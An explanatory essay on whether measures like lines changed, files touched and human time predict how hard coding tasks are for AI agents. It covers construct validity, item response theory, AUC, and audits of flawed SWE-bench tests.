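# Measuring the complexity of tasks given to coding agents

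## What is measured: tasks, complexity, difficulty and validity

A coding agent is a language model with tools that reads a codebase, runs commands and edits files without step-by-step human help. The software that supplies the tools, the prompts and the working loop is called a scaffold. Evaluators usually describe what an agent can do by how many lines of code its solutions change, how many files they touch, and how many hours a skilled person would need for the same tasks. Developers and regulators may also want to use these measures to set capability thresholds, which are levels of ability at which someone must take specified precautions. It is an empirical question whether any of these measures tracks how hard a task is for an agent, and software engineers have argued about similar questions for more than half a century.

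### A coding task, and two invented ones

A typical benchmark task comes from the history of a real software project. The agent receives an issue text, which describes a bug or missing feature much as a user reported it, and a repository, which contains the project's files as they stood just before the change was made. The benchmark's builders withhold the reference patch (often called the gold patch), which is a known correct change, usually written by a human developer. They also withhold the tests, which are small programs that check the code's behaviour. Some tests fail on the old code and should pass once the issue is resolved, while others already pass and must continue to do so. After the agent stops, the evaluator runs the tests on the resulting code. Any change that passes them counts as a success, however little it resembles the reference patch. The agent's pass rate on a task is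 the share of its attempts that pass.

Two invented tasks show that a larger change can be much less difficult than a smaller one. In the rename task, a configuration option must be renamed wherever it occurs. The reference patch adds 120 lines and deletes 120, in 60 hunks (unbroken blocks of changed lines) across 30 files, and an expert finishes in 20 minutes. In the race-condition task, a program occasionally gives wrong results because two of its processes reach the same data in an unlucky order. The reference patch replaces only 3 lines, a fortieth as many, in one hunk of one file. The expert needs 6 hours, eighteen times as long, and spends nearly all of it reproducing the fault and ruling out explanations.

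Maintenance work includes both small changes that take a long time and large changes that are quick to make. El Emam (2000), in *A Methodology for Validating Software Product Metrics*, describes one programmer who spends a long time tracking down a stray pointer in a C program and then changes very few lines, and one who quickly adds a lot of code by copying error checks from another component. Kaner and Bond (2004), in *Software Engineering Metrics*, list race conditions among the bugs that are "often subtle, hard to expose, and hard to replicate".

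### Complexity and difficulty

*Complexity and Difficulty of Items in Learning Systems* (Pelánek, Effenberger and Čechák, 2022), a paper on teaching software, distinguishes complexity measures from difficulty measures by the data they use. Complexity measures use only the item's statement and solution, while difficulty measures use only the record of how solvers performed. For a coding task, 120 added lines is therefore a measure of complexity, and a 40% pass rate is a measure of difficulty for the agents that tried it. The time a human expert needs is also a difficulty measure under this rule, but for human experts. An evaluator who grades agents' tasks by human time is therefore using difficulty for humans to predict difficulty for agents.

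Unlike complexity, difficulty depends on the solver. The race-condition task may be feasible for an agent whose scaffold lets it run the program a thousand times, but infeasible for the same model without that tool. Pelánek and colleagues acknowledge that the distinction is not sharp. Someone counting the concepts in an exercise must decide whether addition and subtraction are one concept or two, and the sensible answer depends on the pupils. Statistical methods such as item response theory can also make a difficulty estimate less dependent on the particular group that produced it.

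In logic puzzles, how well complexity predicts difficulty depends on the puzzle. Pelánek and colleagues report correlations with people's median solving time, where 0 means no relation and 1 a perfect one. The length of the solution path correlates at 0.77 in Rush Hour, a sliding-block puzzle, but at only 0.19 in Sokoban, where the player pushes boxes around a warehouse. For Sudoku, the number of digits given at the start correlates at 0.25, and a tailored combination of measures at 0.84. Among 1,000 mathematical word problems, the easily computed measures correlated only very weakly with difficulty. Pelánek and colleagues also cite an experiment with disguised versions of the Tower of Hanoi puzzle, some of which were 16 times as difficult as others although the underlying problem was the same.

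For 73 Python exercises for beginners, they also searched for the combination of difficulty measures that complexity measures could best match. This combination correlated at 0.98 with solving time (on a logarithmic scale) and at 0.16 with the failure rate. They suspect that biases in how the data arose partly explain the weak result for failure rates. Still, a complexity measure that tracks how long people take may not track how often they fail, which is what an agent's pass rate measures.

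### Construct validity

Difficulty, like complexity in the broad sense, can't be measured directly. Psychologists, who faced this problem first, call such a theoretical quantity a construct. Between 1950 and 1954, a committee of the American Psychological Association worked on specifying what a test's makers should investigate before publishing it. *Construct Validity in Psychological Tests* (Cronbach and Meehl, 1955) addressed the hardest part of that problem, construct validity, which is whether a number measures the property it is said to measure. Since there is no direct measurement to compare the number with, the researcher needs a theory that links the construct to other constructs and to observable things, and must check whether those links hold. If a score reflects what makes coding tasks hard, agents should fail more often on high-scoring tasks, and altering a task to lower its score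 should make it easier.

Two standard checks are that different measures of one construct should agree with each other (convergent validity) and that a measure should agree less with measures of other constructs (discriminant validity). *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (2026) applies the idea to mathematics benchmarks. If several of them all measure mathematical reasoning, models' scores on them should converge. These checks come from psychology, but even there, Schimmack complains in *The Validation Crisis in Psychology*, few researchers follow Cronbach and Meehl's advice, and the validity of many popular measures is therefore unknown.

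A proxy is a number that stands in for a construct. Lines changed may be a decent proxy for effort in one project and a bad one in another. A confounder, which is a third factor that produces a correlation between two others, can make a bad proxy look good. For example, large program files tend to score high on most complexity measures and also to contain more faults, so a measure can seem to predict faults when it only reflects file size.

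The type of scale determines what arithmetic a measure permits. An ordinal scale only ranks. On an interval scale, equal differences mean equal amounts, and a ratio scale adds a true zero, so that "twice as much" makes sense. Temperature in Fahrenheit is an interval scale, as Meneely, Smith and Williams (2010) explain in *Software Metrics Validation Criteria*. The step from 50 to 60 degrees equals the step from 60 to 70, but 50 degrees is not twice as hot as 25. The type of scale also depends on what the number is used to measure. Kaner and Bond discuss the practice of judging software testers by the number of bugs they find. For that purpose, a bug count is a ratio scale only if finding twice as many bugs means a tester is twice as good. Similarly, lines of code is a ratio scale for length, but as a scale of difficulty it fails even to rank the rename task and the race-condition task correctly.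 A capability threshold needs only a trustworthy ranking, but a statement that agents now handle "twice the complexity" needs a ratio scale.

### What software engineers have asked of a measure

*Evaluating software complexity measures* (Weyuker, 1988) sets out the most cited formal standard, nine properties for a measure of program complexity, and finds that none of four well-known measures has them all. *A Formal Evaluation of DepDegree Based on Weyuker's Properties* (Beyer and Häring, 2014) works through each property with small programs. Beyer and Häring's own measure, DepDegree, counts the places in the program that could have supplied the value for each use of a variable, then adds up the counts.

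Weyuker's ninth property requires that joining two pieces of code can produce more complexity than the sum of their separate complexities. For example, suppose one fragment sets *a* to 1 and then, if *b* is 0, resets *a* to 0. Another sets *c* to 1 and then, if *a* is 0, resets *c* to 0. Each fragment alone has a DepDegree of 1, because its condition reads one variable with one source. When the first fragment runs before the second, the condition on *a* has two possible sources, so the total is 3. This exceeds 1 + 1, so DepDegree satisfies the property. Statement count and cyclomatic complexity, which counts the independent paths through a program, fail it because their values for the joined code are just the sums of the values for the pieces.

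Under Weyuker's eighth property, renaming must leave a program's complexity value unchanged. If the option in the rename task is an ordinary identifier in the code, any measure with this property gives the program the same complexity before and after the task, even though the patch changes thirty files. Weyuker's properties concern programs, whereas an agent's task is a change to a program, and the complexity of one does not determine the complexity of the other.

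*On Weyuker's axioms for software complexity measures* (Cherniavsky and Smith, 1991) constructs a measure that satisfies all nine properties but has no practical use. Fenton (1994), in *Software Measurement*, called that criticism invalid but, according to Meneely and colleagues, objected that the properties mix incompatible views of complexity. A 1995 version of the paper, also titled *Software Measurement* (Fenton, 1995), describes the search for a general complexity measure as "doomed to failure" but allows that specific attributes can be measured. The same conclusion seems right for agents. Checking a measure against formal properties can reveal that it is badly built but cannot show that it predicts anything.

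Kitchenham, Pfleeger and Fenton (1995), in *Towards a Framework for Software Measurement Validation*, start instead from the parts of a measurement: the thing measured, the attribute, the unit, the instrument, the protocol for using it and the population to which it applies. For "lines changed", the thing measured is the reference patch, the attribute is its length, the unit is a line, and the protocol has to specify whether blank lines and test files count. Difficulty is not part of this description and has to be added as a separate hypothesis about how two attributes relate. Kitchenham and colleagues also recommend keeping several numbers side by side rather than forcing them into one contrived score. Averaging the rename task's 30 files, 60 hunks and 20 minutes, for example, would give a meaningless number. Morasca, Briand and colleagues, in *Comments on "Towards a Framework for Software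 Measurement Validation"*, disputed the framework's treatment of scale types and said that it misread Weyuker, one of the commentators.

Kaner and Bond thought the formal theory was sound but too intimidating for working engineers, so they offered ten plain questions. The questions cover the measure's purpose and scope; the attribute, its natural scale and how much it varies; the instrument, the scale of its readings and how much they vary; the model that connects the attribute to the readings; and the side effects of using the measure. Two of their remarks apply directly to thresholds. The first is that validation matters more as the stakes rise, and they list informing regulators among the purposes of measurement. The second is that a wider scope brings more confounders, so a measure that works within one team can fail across an industry.

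In *Measuring what Matters* (Bean, Kearns and colleagues, 2025), 29 experts reviewed 445 language-model benchmarks from leading conferences. About 78% of the articles defined what they set out to measure, but nearly half of those definitions were contested. About 53% offered evidence of construct validity, and 16% used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests to compare results. Fewer than one in ten benchmarks used complete real-world tasks. The review is limited by moderate agreement between reviewers (0.52 in a sample of doubly reviewed articles, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect) and by its exclusion of benchmarks that companies released without peer review, which are important for frontier models. Of its eight recommendations, the most relevant to coding is to measure only the intended phenomenon. For example, if an agent fixes a race condition but fails because the tests expect a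 particular error message, the result is a poor measure of its debugging ability.

### From defects to agents

The older validation studies tested whether a measure predicted faults in a component or the effort people spent maintaining it, and none of them considered agents. El Emam sets out the underlying theory that structural properties such as coupling (the degree to which one module uses or is used by others) add to the mental burden of the people who handle the code, which leads to faults and slow maintenance. The theory is supported by psychological research on human short-term memory, which is limited to about seven items. DepDegree is based on the same limit.

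The middle of that chain is missing for a coding agent. A language model can hold thousands of lines in its working text at once, and the causes of its failures may have little to do with what overloads a person. The outcome also differs, because a fault count covers years of work on a component and a pass rate concerns one requested change. Old findings may still apply, since tangled code could be hard for any solver, but researchers have to test that against agents' results. Even for human programmers, El Emam expected only modest correlations, because stress, illness and shifting requirements also cause faults.

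Meneely and colleagues collected 47 validation criteria, some of them contradictory, from 20 papers and concluded that researchers should choose criteria to suit the intended use. When the use is predicting what agents can do, and perhaps setting a threshold, five questions matter most.

1. Does the measure predict success on unseen tasks? A correlation in the data that suggested the measure is weak evidence. The prediction has to hold on tasks that played no part in building it.

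2. Does it add anything once the size is known? If a sophisticated score predicts failure no better than a line count, the line count is cheaper and easier to explain.

3. Does it hold across agents and repositories? One model on one set of Python projects is a case study. A threshold would have to apply to models that do not exist yet.

4. Can anyone compute it before a solution exists? Hunks, files touched and lines changed all come from the reference patch, and for new work there is none. The issue text and the repository are available from the start.

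5. Can it be gamed? Meneely and colleagues give the example of programmers who write needlessly wordy code because their managers count lines. A developer who wanted to stay under a threshold set in files per task could split the rename task into thirty tasks of one file each, and the agent would be no less capable.

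## Observed difficulty: pass rates and item response theory

To test whether a complexity measure predicts success, researchers first need to record success in a usable form. The obvious measure is the pass rate, which is easy to compute but depends on the agents as well as the task.

### Why pass rates depend on the agents

*Beyond Resolution Rates* (Mehtiyev and Assunção, 2026) collected results for 19 agents on SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 tasks from 12 open-source Python projects that engineers had screened for fairness. The agents combined 14 language models with 8 scaffolds, and their pass rates ranged from 15.1% to 79.2%. Of the 500 tasks, 29 were solved by every agent, 55 by none, and 416 by some but not all. The paper acknowledges that a different set of agents could shift these groups. For instance, dropping the weakest models could only lengthen the list of tasks that every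 agent solves, even with the tasks unchanged.

The mix of agents matters as well as their strength. Two scaffolds running Claude Opus 4.5 had the same outcome on 93% of tasks, while pairs of agents that shared a scaffold but used different models agreed on 47% to 88%. Six agents built on one model therefore provide much less information than six unrelated ones. Pass rates also have sampling noise. Each agent tried each task once, so each task's pass rate is based on 19 attempts. For a pass rate near 50%, the standard error is about 11 percentage points, even if we treat the agents as independent.

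### The Rasch model

Examiners have long had a similar problem, since pupils who sit different papers cannot be compared by their raw marks. Item response theory deals with it by estimating the ability of each test-taker and the difficulty of each question together. In its simplest version, the Rasch model, agent ability θ and task difficulty β are single numbers on one scale:

P(success) = σ(θ − β), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z))

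The function σ turns any number into a probability. An agent of ability 1 succeeds with probability σ(1) = 0.73 on a task of difficulty 0, and with probability σ(−1) = 0.27 on a task of difficulty 2. When ability equals difficulty, the probability is one half. Each additional unit of ability multiplies the odds of success by e, about 2.7.

The formula also shows why raw pass rates are a misleading measure of difficulty. A task's pass rate depends on which agents attempt it: a task of difficulty 0 has a pass rate of 27% among agents of ability −1 and 73% among agents of ability 1. The gap between two tasks' pass rates also depends on the agents. Tasks of difficulty 0 and 2 have pass rates of 73% and 27% at ability 1, a gap of 46 points, but 99% and 95% at ability 5, a gap of 4 points.

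The formula uses only the difference θ − β, so adding the same constant to every ability and difficulty leaves the predicted probabilities of success unchanged. The zero point is therefore arbitrary, and researchers have to set it by convention. This means latent difficulty is an interval scale, and calling one task "twice as difficult" as another has no meaning on it. Evaluators can still give the scale an external unit by relating difficulty to the time humans take to complete the tasks.

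When every agent has tried every task equally often, the model ranks tasks exactly as their pass rates do. It improves on pass rates when the data are patchy, such as when mostly strong agents tried one task and mostly weak agents tried another. The model also assumes that all agents find the same tasks hard, so it can't represent an agent that is good at web frameworks but bad at numerical code. And the data don't put an upper limit on the difficulty of a task that no agent solves. Researchers have to constrain it with a prior, an assumption about which values are plausible, so the difficulty estimates for the 55 unsolved tasks would depend heavily on that assumption.

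### AUC

Most of this literature uses AUC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, to judge predictors of success. AUC is the chance that a predictor gave a randomly chosen successful run a higher probability of success than a randomly chosen failed run, so guessing scores 0.5 and a perfect ranking scores 1. For example, a predictor might give two successful runs probabilities of 0.9 and 0.6, and two failed runs 0.7 and 0.2. There are four ways to pair a successful run with a failed one, and the predictor ranks all but one correctly (0.6 against 0.7), so its AUC is 0.75.

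AUC does not measure whether the probabilities are right in absolute terms. It also compares pairs of runs that may come from different agents as well as different tasks, which matters a great deal.

### Predicting difficulty from the task

In *Agent Psychometrics*, Ge, Kryvosheieva and colleagues (2026) tried to predict success on tasks that no agent had yet attempted. They used public results from four benchmarks. SWE-bench Verified and SWE-bench Pro have similar formats, but Pro's tasks are harder and come from a wider range of projects. Terminal-Bench 2.0 sets tasks on the command line. In GSO, the agent must make a program run at least 95% as fast as an expert's optimised version.

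Few agents appear on more than one leaderboard, but the same models and scaffolds recur in different combinations. Ge and colleagues therefore treated an agent's ability as the sum of a model part and a scaffold part, so that P(success) = σ(θ_model + θ_scaffold − β). When they held out combinations whose model and scaffold each appeared elsewhere in the data, this formula predicted the held-out results on SWE-bench Verified with an AUC of 0.930, compared with 0.852 when using each task's average pass rate.

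The fit gives Claude Opus 4.6 an ability of 3.33 and the scaffold mini-SWE-agent −0.46, which add up to 2.87. By the formula, this pair has a 98% chance of solving a task of average difficulty on SWE-bench Verified (−0.87), 92% on SWE-bench Pro (0.41) and 49% on GSO (2.91). These probabilities are inflated because the fit left out the tasks that no agent solved. The scaffold values may also be unreliable, because 46 of the 72 scaffolds occurred only once in the data. In those cases, the fit could attribute some of a strong model's ability to its scaffold.

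The prediction of difficulty had two stages. Ge and colleagues first fitted the Rasch model to the known results. They then described each task by a list of numbers f and looked for weights w and a constant b that reproduced the fitted difficulties, minimising

Σ (β − w·f − b)² + λ‖w‖²

This is ridge regression. The first term penalises wrong predictions and the second penalises large weights, which stops the formula from fitting noise in the data when there are many features and few tasks.

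The features were embeddings and graded features. An embedding is a list of numbers that a language model produces to represent a text, in this case the task description and its reference solution. For the graded features, Claude Opus 4.6 graded each task on a rubric that included the domain knowledge required, the likely debugging effort and the complexity of the solution. A separate agent explored the repository and graded properties such as its size. The standard set had 15 graded features, with ten about the issue text, one about the tests, one about the solution and three about the repository.

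The table gives the AUC on tasks held back from the fitting. The baseline uses only each agent's average pass rate. The oracle is a Rasch model fitted with the held-back results included, so its AUC is the best this kind of model can do. The four rows between the baseline and the combined predictor use graded features alone and add one source of information at a time.

| Information used | SWE-bench Verified | SWE-bench Pro | GSO | Terminal-Bench 2.0 |
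|---|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 0.718 | 0.656 | 0.718 | 0.732 |
| Issue text | 0.786 | 0.718 | 0.710 | 0.789 |
| + repository | 0.797 | 0.735 | 0.713 | 0.796 |
| + tests | 0.833 | 0.748 | 0.728 | 0.797 |
| + reference solution | 0.845 | 0.750 | 0.774 | 0.799 |
| Standard graded features and embeddings combined | 0.841 | 0.763 | 0.787 | 0.792 |
| Oracle | 0.945 | 0.918 | 0.916 | 0.932 |

(The rows that add one source at a time choose their 15 features afresh from a pool of 28, which is how one of them can slightly beat the combined predictor.)

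On SWE-bench Verified, the combined features close a little over half the gap between the baseline and the oracle. On the other three benchmarks, they close between 30% and 41% of it. The most informative source varies by benchmark. For Terminal-Bench, the task description supplies nearly all the information. For GSO, the description alone does not help, and the reference solution brings the largest gain. The sources also overlap, since removing any one of the repository, tests or solution from the full set lowers performance by at most 0.012 on SWE-bench Verified.

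For new work, only the issue text and the repository exist. Using those two, the predictor reaches 0.797 on SWE-bench Verified. This achieves more than half of the full set's gain over the baseline. Results are weaker on benchmarks excluded from fitting. With SWE-bench Pro held out, the graded features scored 0.696, against a baseline of 0.571 and an oracle of 0.913. With GSO held out, they scored 0.743, against 0.637 and 0.912. Ge and colleagues call such predictions a coarse first estimate.

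The choice of grader can matter too. Replacing Claude Opus 4.6 with GPT-5.4 as the grader hardly changed the combined predictor's AUC on SWE-bench Verified (0.842 to 0.835) but lowered it on GSO from 0.804 to 0.701.

These results do not establish what makes a task hard. Ge and colleagues say that their experiments are predictive and cannot show whether tests and solutions create difficulty or only reveal difficulty already present in the issue text. They suspect the former, and suggest testing this with pairs of tasks that differ in only one respect. The cause matters in practice because if agents fail tasks with long solutions more often because those tasks come from badly documented projects, shortening the solutions will not help.

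### How much of the AUC is about tasks

The baseline in the table has no information about tasks at all and still scores about 0.7. Krsteski and Meyer (2026), in *Predicting Task Difficulty Without Rollouts*, explain why. Under the Rasch model, a successful run by agent a on task t outranks a failed run by agent a′ on task t′ when

θ_a − θ_a′ > β_t − β_t′

with predicted difficulties in place of the true ones. If the predictor gives every task the same difficulty, the right-hand side is zero, and AUC becomes the chance that the successful run came from the abler agent. That chance is well above one half, simply because able agents succeed more.

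They checked this on results from 497 agents and 5,230 tasks in 17 benchmarks, which cover mathematics, web navigation and cybersecurity as well as coding. Giving every task the same difficulty produced an AUC of 0.715. Giving each task the average difficulty of its benchmark produced 0.806, although this cannot distinguish tasks within a benchmark. The fitted difficulties reached 0.937. An AUC of 0.8 therefore does not show whether a method can tell which tasks in a benchmark are harder. The comparisons in *Agent Psychometrics* remain valid because they include a baseline, but the relevant figure is the gain over that baseline, 0.123 on SWE-bench Verified, rather than the AUC of 0.841.

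Krsteski and Meyer prefer Spearman's rank correlation, which compares the predicted order of tasks with the observed order. They also standardised difficulty within each benchmark, so that a predictor gets no credit for identifying which benchmarks are harder. Their features came from descriptions of the task, its environment and the available actions, plus a reasoning trace that Claude Sonnet 4.6 wrote about them. The most useful single kind of feature was entropy, which measures the uncertainty in a small language model's prediction of each next word in that trace.

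By this stricter test, the length of the task text correlated with difficulty at 0.086, the entropy features at 0.193 and all features together at 0.399. On benchmarks left out of the fitting, the correlation for all features fell to 0.225. It also varied widely, with a standard deviation across benchmarks about as large as the average correlation. In a variant of the analysis, the predictor picked the harder of two tasks from the same benchmark 68% of the time, and 60% of the time on an unseen benchmark, compared with 50% by chance.

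These results are much weaker than the AUC figures, but the predictor also had less information, since it saw neither tests nor reference solutions. They suggest that a correlation of 0.3 with observed difficulty would be respectable for a single measure such as lines changed.

### When the tests are wrong

Both studies treat the benchmark's pass/fail results as correct. The Rasch model cannot distinguish a hard task from a broken one, and several audits from 2025 and 2026 found many broken tasks.

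Some tests reject correct solutions. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) describes an audit of 138 tasks that its model o3 did not consistently solve in 64 runs. At least six engineers reviewed each task, and they found serious flaws in 59.4% of the tasks. In 35.5%, the tests required particular implementation details. For example, one task is to show Python type hints in a tool's diagrams, but its tests import a function called `get_annotation`, a name that does not appear in the issue. In another 18.8%, the tests checked behaviour outside the issue. One such issue describes a single fault in a mathematical function, but the tests cover three. The 59.4% rate does not apply to the whole benchmark, because OpenAI picked tasks that models often failed. The flawed tasks make up at least 16% or so of all 500 tasks, since the audit did not cover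 the rest.

Aggarwal and Hu (2026), in *Spec-Test Coverage Gap*, examined all 500 tasks in SWE-bench Verified. They used two language models to judge, from each issue and its tests, whether the tests would reject some reasonable, correct fix. Among tasks whose tests had already been assessed, the pair flagged 89% of those that human audits had found too strict and 4% of those known to be fine. Across SWE-bench Verified, the pair flagged 23% of tasks. The 30 best submissions solved an average of 31% of the flagged tasks and 88% of the others. The pair had flagged 85% of the tasks that none of the 30 solved.

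A low pass rate doesn't prove that the failed patches were correct, so Aggarwal and Hu had a model loosen the disputed requirements and reran 2,186 failed patches. Of these, 61% passed. That figure is an upper limit on the share that were correct, because looser tests also let more wrong patches through. When the model had to loosen tests that neither judge had flagged, 29% of failed patches passed. The gap between 29% and 61% is hard to explain by loosening alone.

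This changes how to read some earlier evidence. Of the 55 tasks that none of the 19 agents solved, 12 have reference patches of at most ten changed lines in one file. Mehtiyev and Assunção attribute ten of these failures to poor architectural judgement, typically because agents patched a symptom and not its cause. One of the ten is a Django task in which a template filter fails to join an ordinary string to a lazily evaluated one. They count repairing the filter as fixing the symptom. According to Aggarwal and Hu, the issue concerns only the filter, and a repair there fails because one test adds two lazy integers. In another of the ten, the issue is that a date widget crashes on huge numbers, but the test requires the widget to return exactly the string "0-0-0". For at least these two tasks, the tests seem to explain the failures better than the agents' reasoning does.

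Other tests accept wrong solutions, and estimates of how often this happens vary widely. *SWE-ABS* (Yu, Cao and colleagues, 2026) generated extra tests for SWE-bench Verified and ran them on 11,041 patches that had passed. The extra tests rejected 19.78% of the patches, which lowered the leading agent's score from 78.8% to 62.2%. In one task, 25 patches that would break on any non-string password pass because the original test only tries strings. An earlier method of generating tests had rejected about 1% of the same patches. *TestJack* (Yao, Wang and colleagues, 2026) wrote tests from each task's stated requirements, kept only those that the reference solution passed, and rejected 7.6% of passing runs on SWE-bench Verified. *What's in a Benchmark?* (2026) cites a similar figure, 7.8%, from a study of three systems.

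I would put more weight on the lower figures.

Yao and colleagues ran the *SWE-ABS* method on three other benchmarks, and their audit confirmed only about half of its rejections. Yu and colleagues also found that their new tests for 53 of the 500 tasks contained details copied from the reference patch, and had to correct those tests.

Agents can also pass without solving the problem themselves. *What's in a Benchmark?* summarises a manual check of 251 patches that an early GPT-4 agent produced on the original SWE-bench. In 32.67% of cases, the issue text contained the complete solution. It is harder to rule out that a model memorised the solution in training. OpenAI got GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash to reproduce reference patches or exact details of issues for certain tasks. In *Schrödinger's Code Repository* (2026), experts revealed issues piece by piece to models that had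 no access to the repository. Every model produced information it had not been given on more than 65% of SWE-bench Verified tasks, and recalled the patch or tests on more than 18%. Models may also have memorised parts of the projects, not only the tasks. *Cross-Context Verification* (2026) cites a 2025 study in which models recalled file paths up to 76% of the time for repositories in the benchmark and at most 53% of the time for others.

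When tests require details that the issue doesn't spell out, the pass rate partly measures what a model remembers about the project. One Django task requires a parameter named `edit_only`, which the issue does not explicitly ask for. GPT-5.2 solved it after recalling, in its written reasoning, that Django had added such a parameter around version 4.1.

The newer benchmark SWE-bench Pro has the same problem. OpenAI recommended it in February 2026 and withdrew the recommendation in July. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* estimates that about 30% of the benchmark's 731 public tasks are broken. Yao and colleagues rejected 29.2% of passing runs on the benchmark. A revised edition, *SWE-Bench Pro V2* (2026), repaired some tasks, discarded others and kept 642.

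### What test errors do to a correlation

Let s be the share of an agent's attempts that are truly correct, a the chance that the tests reject a correct attempt, and b the chance that they accept a wrong one. The recorded pass rate is then

s(1 − a) + (1 − s)b

Suppose two tasks are equally difficult, with s = 0.8 for both. The first has strict tests (a = 0.6, b = 0), which give it a recorded pass rate of 32%, while the second has weak tests (a = 0, b = 0.5) and a recorded pass rate of 90%. A complexity measure that correctly rates the two tasks as equal will seem inaccurate when compared with these pass rates.

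If such errors are unrelated to complexity, they act as noise and pull every correlation towards zero. Suppose they cause 40% of the variance in recorded difficulty. A true correlation of 0.5 would then be observed as 0.5 × √0.6, or about 0.39, so a complexity measure may be better than its observed correlation suggests.

Errors that correlate with complexity are worse, because they can create a correlation or hide one. When a change touches thirty files, the tests can check for more specific names and return values, so large tasks may fail more often for reasons unrelated to the agent. Mehtiyev and Assunção compared the 12 small unsolved tasks with 25 small tasks that every agent solved, and the results hint at this effect. Patch size did not differ significantly, but the unsolved tasks had an average of 2.42 tests that the fix must turn from failing to passing, compared with 1.24 for the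 solved tasks. They compared 90 features, so a few differences should appear by chance, though this one was among the strongest.

Weak tests can instead make a task look easier than it is. A larger task has more requirements that the tests may fail to check, so wrong solutions may pass more easily. Yao and colleagues rejected 43.5% of passing runs on DeepSWE, a benchmark of long tasks written from scratch, compared with 7.6% on SWE-bench Verified, although the mix of agents also differed. Tasks that need only a small change can have the same problem. In the race-condition task, a patch that merely adds a short delay could pass every test and make the task look easy, because the order of events that triggers the bug would rarely occur while the tests ran.

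Suspect tests probably distort difficulty estimates most at the top of the scale, where they affect most of the tasks that no leading agent solves. A capability threshold set by the hardest tasks would depend on those suspect tests.

Researchers can at least check how much a result depends on bad tasks by recomputing the correlation without flagged tasks or with repaired tests. Krsteski and Meyer suggest looking for bad tasks by comparing observed and predicted difficulty. The `edit_only` task was 1.41 standard deviations harder than predicted, and a task whose patch GPT-5.2 could recite was 0.56 standard deviations easier. Both differences are in the expected direction, but these are only two cases, and the method needs results from earlier agent runs.

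## Lines of code

The amount of code involved is the simplest property to compare with agents' results. Companies already use it to describe what their models can do. According to Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Opus 5.5* (2026), one early tester finished a "680,000-line code migration" in under a day. That could mean the model changed 680,000 lines, or that it moved a codebase of that length to a new framework and edited only part of it.

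"Lines of code" can refer to at least three quantities:

- **Patch size** is the number of lines that the reference patch changes. It is 3 for the race-condition task.
- **Repository size** is the number of lines in the project as the agent finds it. If the rename task and the race-condition task came from the same project, they would have the same repository size.
- **Program size** is the number of lines in a program that the agent has to write from nothing. It matters in benchmarks such as Epoch AI's *MirrorCode* and *ProgramBench*, in which agents rebuild existing programs without seeing their source code.

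A one-character correction to an operating system has a patch size of one line and a repository size of millions of lines, so a large value on one measure is weak evidence of large values on the others.

### Counting rules

A physical line is the text between two line breaks, while a logical line is one complete statement, however the programmer lays it out. A function call with ten arguments can take up one physical line or twelve, depending on the project's formatting rules, but it is always one logical line. Counts also differ in whether they include blank lines and comments.

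Counting logical lines removes differences in layout but not in style. In Python, a programmer can add up the prices of all items in stock with a single statement. Another programmer might get the same result with four statements that set a total to zero, loop over the items, check whether each is in stock and add its price.

Evaluators also need a rule for counting altered lines, because most comparison tools show an altered line as one deletion plus one addition. The rename task has a patch size of 120 if each altered line counts once and 240 if additions and deletions count separately.

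The programming language also matters. *How Does Context Affect the Distribution of Software Maintainability Metrics?* (2013) examined 39 measures of code and found that the language affected the distribution of 35 of them. The paper recommends comparing only systems with the same language, the same application domain and a similar number of past changes. Benchmarks for agents often mix languages, and in MirrorCode the agent may have to rebuild a Go program in Ada. Program size in MirrorCode has to mean the length of the original, since the agent's version could be much longer or shorter.

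### What size predicts about human work

Much of the older research on changed lines concerns code churn, the amount a component changes over a period of time. *Use of Relative Code Churn Measures to Predict System Defect Density* (Nagappan and Ball, 2005) studied the changes between Windows Server 2003 and its first service pack. The code had about 45 million lines, compiled into 2,465 binaries. The study tried to predict each binary's defect density, the number of defects per thousand lines.

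Absolute measures, such as the number of lines changed and the total number of lines, together explained only 5% of the variation in defect density. Relative measures explained 81%. These included changed lines as a share of all lines, changed files as a share of all files, and weeks of editing per file. To test the model on unseen data, Nagappan and Ball built it on two thirds of the binaries and predicted the defect densities of the rest. The predicted and actual densities had a rank correlation of 0.93.

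Part of the contrast may be arithmetic, because defect density and some of the relative measures both have length as their denominator. Suppose two binaries each have 10 defects and 100 changed lines, but one is 1,000 lines long and the other 100,000. Their relative churn is 10% and 0.1%, and their defect densities are 10 and 0.1 per thousand lines. Relative churn predicts density perfectly here, even though the binaries differ only in length. This is probably not the whole explanation, because the absolute measures included total length and did little better after transformations such as taking logarithms. But a 16-fold advantage for relative measures overstates what they add.

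Applying relative churn to agents' tasks by dividing patch size by repository size would also be a mistake. A 3-line fix would score as easier in a project of a million lines than in one of a thousand, yet it seems likely to be harder for an agent that has to find those three lines. Relative churn measures how much of a component has been disturbed, which is relevant to leftover defects, but it doesn't measure how difficult a single change is to make.

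*Questioning software maintenance metrics* (Sjøberg, Anda and Mockus, 2012) is the most useful study of maintenance effort, small but well designed. It used four systems that did the same job with different code. This matters because large systems usually do more than small ones, so it is hard to tell whether the length of the code or the complexity of the job makes them harder to maintain. Six hired developers carried out three maintenance tasks on the systems, and the researchers compared their effort with a range of measures. One was the Maintainability Index, which combines several properties of code into one score. Others counted "code smells", patterns that experienced programmers regard as warning signs, such as a class that does far too much.

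The measures gave inconsistent results, so they lacked convergent validity. Only system size and low cohesion (largely unrelated code grouped together) were strongly associated with greater effort. Sjøberg and colleagues concluded that maintainability measures other than size may not reflect future effort at all.

With only four systems, though, chance could produce a strong association. A measure unrelated to effort would put four systems in the right order one time in 24, and the study tried many measures. The result is better evidence against the elaborate measures than for size as a predictor of effort. It does set a standard for the elaborate measures, which have to predict something that a line count does not. Cyclomatic complexity, for example, mostly rises and falls with length.

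### Patch size and agents' success

The figures most often quoted for agents concern SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of 500 tasks. The people who screened the tasks estimated how long each would take an experienced engineer who knew the codebase. *What skills does SWE-bench Verified evaluate?* (Brand and Denain, 2025), an analysis for the research institute Epoch AI, compared these estimates with the reference patches.

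| Estimated time for an engineer | Share of tasks | Average lines changed |
|---|---|---|
| Under 15 minutes | 39% | 5 |
| 15 minutes to 1 hour | 52% | 14 |
| 1 to 4 hours | 8% | 50 |

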